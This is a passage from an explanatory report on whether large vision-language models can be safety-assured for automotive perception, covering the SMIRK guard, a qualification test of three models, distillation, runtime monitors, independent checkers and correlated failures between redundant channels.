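SMIRK's guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It takes the part of the picture inside the detector's box, reduces it to about 3% of its original size, and reconstructs it. Because it has practised only on training images, it should rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. For $m$ image values $x_i$ and rebuilt values $x'_i$, the guard rejects the detection if

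$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i - x'_i)^2 > 0.004$$

On the verification data, the guard rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. It also wrongly rejected 2,762 correct detections of people. The published counts by type of pedestrian show that 2,546 of these, or 92%, were of male pedestrians, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The detector had found him in 99.9% of his images. The guard was trained only on people in casual or business clothes, so his work clothes probably led to the rejections.

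An emergency brake should clearly recognise people who work on roads. Once the guard has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking altogether. The guard is inactive within 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

This case shows why it is useful to know what is in the training data. An engineer who sees the pattern in the errors can check which clothes the figures in the training data wore, add construction workers and repeat the test.

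### A qualification test in Gothenburg

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for choosing between vision-language models before building one into a car. The researchers selected 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, all taken in Boston by a car's front camera. They prompted each model to list the cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians and traffic lights in the picture, repeating the word for each additional object of the same type.

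Two people labelled the images by hand under the same rules, each labelling half and then checking the other's half. The researchers report perfect agreement between them, but checking someone else's labels is a weaker test of agreement than having both people label every image independently.

If $G$ is the correct list and $L$ the model's list, the error rate for an image is

$$\frac{|L \setminus G| + |G \setminus L|}{|G \cup L|}$$

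The numerator counts the objects the model missed plus those it wrongly added, and the denominator counts every object in the picture or on the model's list. Suppose a picture contains two cars and a pedestrian, and the model lists a car, a pedestrian and a bus. It has missed a car and wrongly added a bus, which makes two errors out of four objects, or 50%.

| Result | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
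|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a completely correct list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Missed objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

All three models missed far more objects than they invented. GPT-4.5-preview missed fewer than GPT-4o but invented more. SMIRK's developers faced the same trade-off and adjusted it by setting a confidence threshold of 0.448. With the Gothenburg prompt, the models return only words, so a developer would have to reword the prompt or extract probabilities from the model to get similar control.

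These results are weak evidence about current systems, because OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.5-preview (early 2025). The differences between the three models are also weak evidence about scale, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models.

The score is also a crude measure of danger. Missing the sixth car in a queue counts as much as missing a pedestrian in front of the bumper, and the models don't have to locate the objects. Some errors may also be disagreements about rules, such as the rule to leave out objects that aren't "clearly visible". The method is still useful because a developer can apply it unchanged to a newer model and count pedestrians separately.

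### Training data and unseen tests

If a carmaker replaced SMIRK's detector with a large vision-language model prompted to detect whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, AMLAS would still require the carmaker to show that the training data were relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Web-scale training data fail the relevance requirement because most of the images don't show a road from a car. Nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of images the way SMIRK's developers inspected theirs, and Mahawatta Dona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what their models were trained on.

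Here scale makes safety harder to demonstrate, even when it improves the model. A broad collection of images probably contains many construction workers, so a large model trained on it may well recognise them better than SMIRK's guard did. But the carmaker would have to show this by testing, without a list of gaps in the training data to guide the tests.

The verification images must also have had no influence on training. It is doubtful that nuScenes meets this requirement, since it has been public for years, and training on larger web collections makes overlap more likely. The carmaker can avoid overlap by taking new pictures with its own cameras after the model's training has ended and keeping them private. The size of the training collection then no longer affects the risk of overlap, but each important test condition still needs enough new images.

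### Versions and repeatable answers

An assessor approves a particular version of a system, so the model inside it must stay unchanged. In principle, a model with 235 billion parameters can meet this demand as easily as one with 7.5 million. In practice, companies offer many of the largest models only through their own servers and can withdraw them. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5-preview from its API in July 2025, so a product that depended on it would have stopped working. A carmaker can avoid this by using a model whose weights it can download and store.

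Output is repeatable if the same image and prompt always give the same answer. Software can get close to this by always taking the most probable token instead of picking one at random. Small differences can remain because computers round sums, so a total depends slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. A busy server may change that order between requests, and if two answers are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model gives. In an additional experiment, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues ran LLaVA and a GPT-4o checker twice on the same 1,000 images, and the results differed on at least six.

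Engineers can make a model repeatable by fixing the order of its calculations, though this usually slows it down. This is a little harder when a model is so large that it has to run on several processors at once, but still possible. A repeatable model can still give wrong answers, but investigators can reproduce the error after an accident.

### Timing on the car's computer

More parameters clearly hurt response time here. SMIRK's recognition software typically took 22 milliseconds per image and at most 51.6, within the 100 milliseconds available at ten images a second. The models in the Gothenburg test took six seconds on average in a small sample. SMIRK has less than four seconds before impact, so a six-second answer would come too late.

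Neither measurement comes from a car's own computer, and engineers could make a language model much faster than that. But there is a limit. To produce each token, the processor normally has to read all the weights it uses from memory, so

$$\text{time per token} \ge \frac{\text{size of the weights in use}}{\text{memory speed}}$$

At one byte per parameter and a memory speed of 250 gigabytes a second, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights needs at least 32 milliseconds per token, and a 32-billion-parameter model needs at least 128. The smaller model might manage a one-word answer in time if it could process the image fast enough, but the larger one could not. Yet demonstrations began to give large, consistent gains at 32 billion parameters in Wang and colleagues' tests on unusual pictures.

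### The prompt as part of the product

With a prompted model, the assessor also has to approve the exact prompt, because a single sentence can affect safety. One rule in the Gothenburg prompt tells the model to leave out pedestrians on pavements. This makes the answers easier to mark, but it could be fatal in an emergency braking system, which has to detect people before they step into the road. For this or a similar reason, SMIRK's crossing pedestrians start five metres from the edge of the road, and the detector needs to recognise them as they approach. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues arrived at the Gothenburg wording by trial and did not compare it with other prompts.

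Larger models follow prompts more closely, even when the demonstrations are wrong, so this helps only if the prompt is right. A carmaker would therefore need to review the prompt as a safety requirement, as carefully as it would review the four-second rule.

### Changing the standards or rejecting the models

In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the UN working group examine "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan sees benefits, including more flexible responses to traffic, but worries that it may be hard to reproduce a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. It suggests identifying the issues first and then deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

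A Dutch proposal from the same month goes further. It would regulate AI by auditing the manufacturer's processes for data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would not need special AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update.

Traceability from requirements to code has always been a means of finding mistakes, and a standard that requires it could exclude a safer product whose inner workings are harder to explain. Fast updates can save lives when a manufacturer has found a dangerous fault, but a new version can also introduce faults. A careful process can still leave errors in place. SMIRK's developers followed one, and their safety case contains two different limits for the same requirement.

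Mahawatta Dona and colleagues' results support the opposite view, that the models fail the test. A system that correctly lists the objects in fewer than three out of ten clear daytime pictures is unfit for use in an emergency brake, whatever the standard requires of its training data. The researchers also argue that existing standards give too little concrete guidance on checking such models, and that neither testing before deployment nor checking during operation is enough alone. However, their evidence covers only three old models, and a much better score from a new one would still leave open the questions about its data, version and timing.

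Most of the demands don't need to change. A carmaker can freeze a model, make its output repeatable, fix its prompt and collect private test images, and a model too slow for the car to brake in time is unsafe under any standard. But the developer of a web-scale model can't meet the current demand for known and complete training data. If regulators relax that demand, independent tests will have to provide more of the evidence in the safety case, including tests for conditions that nobody can check against a list of the training data.

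A carmaker that buys its model also needs the supplier's cooperation. Britain has raised a related problem in the UN group, where it is considering whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This could avoid repeating the same assessment for every type of car, but suppliers might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could be unclear.

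## Using large models inside a safety-assured system

A carmaker that can't show what data a large model learned from, or how rarely it fails, can still benefit from using it where the safety claim doesn't depend on the model's answers. The model could label images in a data centre, train a smaller network that goes into the car, monitor that network during operation, or plan the driving while a separate component checks each plan. All of these uses shift the need for safety evidence to another component, but some still require more evidence about the large model than they seem to.

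DARPA, the research agency of the United States military, considers current assurance methods inadequate for making the safety claim about the large model itself when it is used in open, unconstrained surroundings. Its SAFRON programme concerns robots that run on foundation models and carry out spoken or written instructions in such surroundings. Earlier autonomous systems had narrow, precise operating conditions, as SMIRK does, and engineers could test against those. The problems DARPA names are hallucination (output with no basis in the input), false confidence in reasoning, and jailbreaking, where someone words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. The call for proposals closed in January 2025, and the research is still under way.

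### Labels, rare scenes and tests

A large model that works offline uses recorded drives or written requirements to produce labels, lists of unusual scenes, or new tests. It never sends commands to the car. It can spend minutes on each image, and people can check its output before anyone relies on it.

SemaLens, a set of tools that Mavridou and colleagues proposed in November 2025, uses vision-language models such as CLIP to examine the perception network. One tool measures coverage by comparing each test image with a phrase such as "a road in fog" and counting the condition as covered if the similarity is above a threshold. Engineers could use it to discover, for example, that a large unlabelled collection has almost no pictures taken at dusk. A second tool would generate test images that fit a written requirement, and a third would search old accident videos for risky sequences. A fourth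 would translate the network's internal vectors into CLIP's vector space, so that engineers could check whether a network that classifies an object as a truck has also detected "metallic" and "rectangular".

A coverage tool of this kind might have revealed that the training data for SMIRK's guard included no one in work clothes, but only if an engineer had included work clothes in the list of phrases. Mavridou and colleagues call their work a "research idea paper", and it contains a worked example but no measured results.

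The same proposal uses a language model to rewrite ambiguous requirements. The model produces several precise versions of an English sentence, the software shows the engineer situations in which they differ, and the engineer rejects the wrong versions. This is a good use of an unreliable model, because a person can check its output far more easily than write it. Program code is harder to check. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* that code from a language model can pass its tests and still contain faults.

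Labelling errors in the data affect the car, and they do the most harm in the final test. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and the model that labelled the test images missed 60 of those 100. The test then counts only 40 misses, so the miss rate appears to be 0.4% instead of 1%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in text in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When they used one language model to mark the answers of others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it made the same mistakes.

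Waymo describes a similar risk in its development. It uses an AI "Critic" to find poor driving in its records. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model, so blind spots in that model could affect all three.

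A developer who uses a large model offline to produce labels and tests has to prove that they are good enough, as with labels and tests from any other source. By the rule of three, people would have to check 3,000 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. The images for the final verification need labels from people, or from a source whose weaknesses differ from the model's.

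### A small network with a large teacher

In distillation, developers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The teacher processes driving images and gives each category a probability, and the student learns to match these probabilities. Sathyam and Li give the usual formulas. If the teacher's raw score for category $i$ is $z_i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad L = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

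where $q_i$ is the student's probability, computed in the same way, and $L$ is the loss that training lowers. The number $T$, called the temperature, controls how evenly the probability is spread. Say the teacher's scores for one object are 6 for "pedestrian", 3 for "cyclist" and 0 for "bin". At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, which gives the student more information about which categories look alike than the bare label "pedestrian" would. The images don't need human labels, so the developer can use far more of them.

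Waymo says its teacher models are too big to run in a vehicle, so it distils them into smaller ones that retain most of their ability. NVIDIA's position on Alpamayo, its driving model, is less clear. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*, the company presents the Alpamayo models as teachers for carmakers to distil and validate, not as software to run directly in cars. But NVIDIA says on its product page that Alpamayo is deployed in one half of its driving software. Both statements could be true if the deployed version is a distilled one.

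Distillation deals well with the practical objections to large models. The student can be small enough to run within 100 milliseconds, its version stays fixed, and the carmaker chooses its training images. But the student can inherit the teacher's errors, such as labeling a person lying in the road as debris. It may also lose some of the teacher's abilities, especially in rare cases, because these hardly affect the average loss. Wu and colleagues list heavy model compression as a cause of lower robustness, so a carmaker can't reuse the teacher's robustness tests for the student.

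The carmaker therefore has to build the same safety case for the student as for any other small network, however large its teacher is. The requirement for unseen verification images becomes stricter, because a teacher that saw them during pretraining could pass information about them to the student. The images therefore have to be new to both networks.

### Vision-language models as robot monitors

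A large model can also serve as the runtime monitor. It receives the same scene as the main network, perhaps with data from other sensors, and warns of danger. If it works, the system can tolerate a main network that fails more often. The monitor can fail by missing a danger, warning too late, or warning so often that the system becomes useless.

SemaLens includes a monitor, which Mavridou and colleagues illustrate with an experimental NASA rover. Once the rover is on a path, it must eventually reach a traffic cone. Software turns this requirement into a small automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For each camera image, CLIP scores how well it matches a caption for "on the path" and one for "cone", and a score above 0.4 counts as true. In the example, the image sequence meets the requirement from the third image onward.

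The logic in this monitor is exact, but its inputs are CLIP's outputs, which can be wrong. Richards found that altering road images changed CLIP's hazard classification in about 14% of cases, and such a change here would send the automaton into the wrong state. The monitor also could never trigger an emergency stop, because its rule is about what must happen eventually, and a rover that is still moving hasn't yet broken it. A safety monitor needs rules with a deadline, or rules about what must never happen.

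In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) measured how well vision-language models perform as monitors. They labelled each of the 34,912 frames in 25 recordings of mobile robots among people and obstacles as "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe", mostly by the distance to the nearest person or object. They then tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) on classifying the frames, none of which had been trained for the task. The input was between 2 and 32 recent frames, with or without data on the robot's motion and distance to obstacles.

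Qwen had the best accuracy, at 73.4%. A program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No model in any set-up recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur or blocked views at the moment of contact may be the cause. The labels may also contribute, since they depend on exact distances that the prompt didn't mention. But supplying obstacle distances from the robot's laser scanner didn't help the models recognise unsafe frames.

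The models differed in how well their confidence indicated whether they were right. Qwen was consistently more confident when it was right, though the correlation was modest, between 0.29 and 0.35 with camera frames alone. InternVL was more confident when it was wrong if given 26 or more frames, with correlations of around −0.5. Qwen also had the lowest calibration error overall, followed by LLaVA and then InternVL, but this ranking doesn't show whether Qwen's confidence was close to its accuracy.

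For earliness, the researchers counted a "potentially unsafe" answer as a warning and looked at 86 unsafe events. A warning is useful only if it leaves time to stop:

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + T_{\text{braking}} + T_{\text{margin}}$$

They called a warning actionable if it came at least this long before the event, but no more than a few seconds earlier than that. The table uses their longest allowance, five extra seconds.

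| | InternVL, 2 frames | InternVL, 6 frames | Qwen, 6 frames and sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable warning | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Too early | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| Too late | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| No warning | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy on all frames | 66.1% | 54.3% | 70.3% |

With six frames, InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events. Farooq and colleagues take results like this as a sign that the models can notice developing danger even when they fail to recognise the dangerous moment. They may be right, but a monitor that warned on every frame would have given a warning before all 86 events, and the model that came closest to doing this got nearly half of all frames wrong. The table also omits warnings that were not followed by an event. Before basing a safety claim on such a monitor, a developer would have to show that it has a low rate of missed events and a tolerable rate of false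 alarms on a robot that reacts to the warnings. Larger models, or small ones trained for the task, may do much better than these three.

### Driving models behind a separate check

A carmaker can also have a second component check the large model's output. The model uses sensor data to propose a path for the next few seconds, and the checker either accepts the path or substitutes a safe action, such as braking. The safety claim then depends mainly on the checker.

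Waymo says one part of its cars' foundation model combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini analyzes unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the slower part can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to work alone. It says a separate layer in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

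Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end model, so it has an interest in making this argument.

NVIDIA describes a similar design in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end AI system runs beside a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super gives a written account of its reasoning with each path, which NVIDIA says helps engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice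 of action. But the same model produces both the account and the path, so the account can't serve as an independent check.

These descriptions come from the developers and don't include how often the checkers step in or how often they miss a dangerous plan. Waymo's road record covers the whole system, so it doesn't provide these rates either. A safety case would have to show that the checker catches dangerous plans, that its fallback is safe (hard braking on a motorway may not be), and that it doesn't fail on the same occasions as the model it checks.

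### Misses with a shared cause

Failing on the same occasions matters more than it may seem to. Suppose two channels each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 cases, and the car hits the pedestrian only if both miss. If the misses are independent, both channels miss together in

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

of cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as a dark coat at night, that defeats both. One case in 100,000 then defeats both channels, which is a thousand times as many as before. The independent misses add almost nothing to this.

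Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

| Correlation between failures | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 100 million cases |
| 0.01 | once in 1 million |
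| 0.1 | once in 100,000 |
| 0.6 | once in 17,000 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second channel doesn't even halve the number of accidents.

Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. Showing a joint miss rate of one in 100 million directly takes about 300 million cases without a joint miss, while showing a rate of one in 10,000 for a single channel takes about 30,000 cases without a miss. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. Under their most favourable assumptions, they arrived at 1.5 trillion for a single system and 52 million for two independent ones. A correlation of only 0.01 between the two systems raised the second figure to 37 billion.

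A developer can't assume that two channels fail independently. Testers have to check whether the channels fail together more often than chance predicts, and joint failures are extremely rare if the design is good. Gottschalk and colleagues show that this check takes about as many test cases as testing the whole system directly.

### Correlated errors in real models

Large models are likely to share errors because their developers train them on similar collections of web images and text, which have the same gaps and the same wrong captions. Many models contain the same image encoder or a closely related one, and two distilled models may have been trained from the same teacher model. Some scenes are also hard for any system that relies on a camera.

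Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise letters and everyday objects, and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the networks in a pair. Using different network designs made hardly any difference. Using separate training images helped most, lowering the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on letters. A special training method could reduce it to zero, but made the individual networks worse. Using views of the same object from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation further, but the networks were still far from independent. The correlation was close to 1 on the images where the networks were most certain, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on confidence.

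These networks were wrong on roughly 9 to 34% of images, and the correlation between them may not hold for systems that fail once in 10,000 cases. The researchers say their findings don't carry over directly to cameras, laser scanners and radar, which differ physically.

Kim and colleagues studied much larger models, but on text. They compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked randomly among the wrong options. When more accurate models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make up a larger share of an accurate model's "errors".

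Even so, the finding suggests that a second model adds less protection as models improve. A pair of better models can still be safer. If each channel's failure rate falls to a tenth of its previous value while the correlation between their failures doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, joint failures fall to about a fifth. But this improvement comes from the models' accuracy, and a developer who multiplied the two failure rates would greatly overstate it.

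Running the same model twice is an even weaker check than comparing different models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, on a path-following task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Different models can also share errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents examples in which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the image. Shared language priors are a likely cause, but the examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are.

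### What a simple checker can judge

The best protection against shared causes of failure is a checker that works quite differently from the large model. Critics object that a checker simple enough to assure can't verify the large model's interpretation of a scene, such as whether a police officer is waving the car through. If a few hundred lines of code could do that, they argue, the large model would be unnecessary.

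Defenders reply that the checker only has to verify a narrower property. For example, it can require that the car is always able to stop within the free distance $d$ ahead:

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} < d$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration. At 70 km/h, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres. The checker can take $d$ from radar or a laser scanner, and it doesn't matter whether the obstacle is a person, a bin or an overturned trailer. Engineers can trace every line of this check to a requirement, as ISO 26262 demands.

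This reply is convincing for solid objects already in the car's path, but less so for a person on the pavement who may be about to step out. A checker that ignored this possibility would not protect people who do step out, but one that assumed everyone might do so would make the car very slow on any busy street. The checker therefore needs a prediction of who will step out, and that again requires a learned model.

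The reply fails when the danger depends on what something means. A car can pass a stopped school bus without coming near any object, as Waymo's cars did, and so satisfy the distance rule. To enforce the law on school buses, the checker has to recognise the bus and its flashing lights, which is a perception task with the usual difficulty of proving that it works reliably. Waymo describes its checking layer as "AI-based", with techniques from reinforcement learning and ideas from generative AI. That probably lets it judge more situations than a distance rule could, but it also means that the checker requires much of the safety evidence that a simple one would not.

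A checker's usefulness also depends on where it gets its information. Waymo wrote in 2025 that its foundation model produces both paths and signals for checking them. A checker that depends on the main model's list of objects can't stop the car for a pedestrian missing from that list, however carefully engineers have verified the checker's code. Radar or laser distance measurements that bypass the large model avoid this problem and support a claim about collisions with solid objects. For flooded roads, hand signals and school buses, the safety case would still depend on a learned model.
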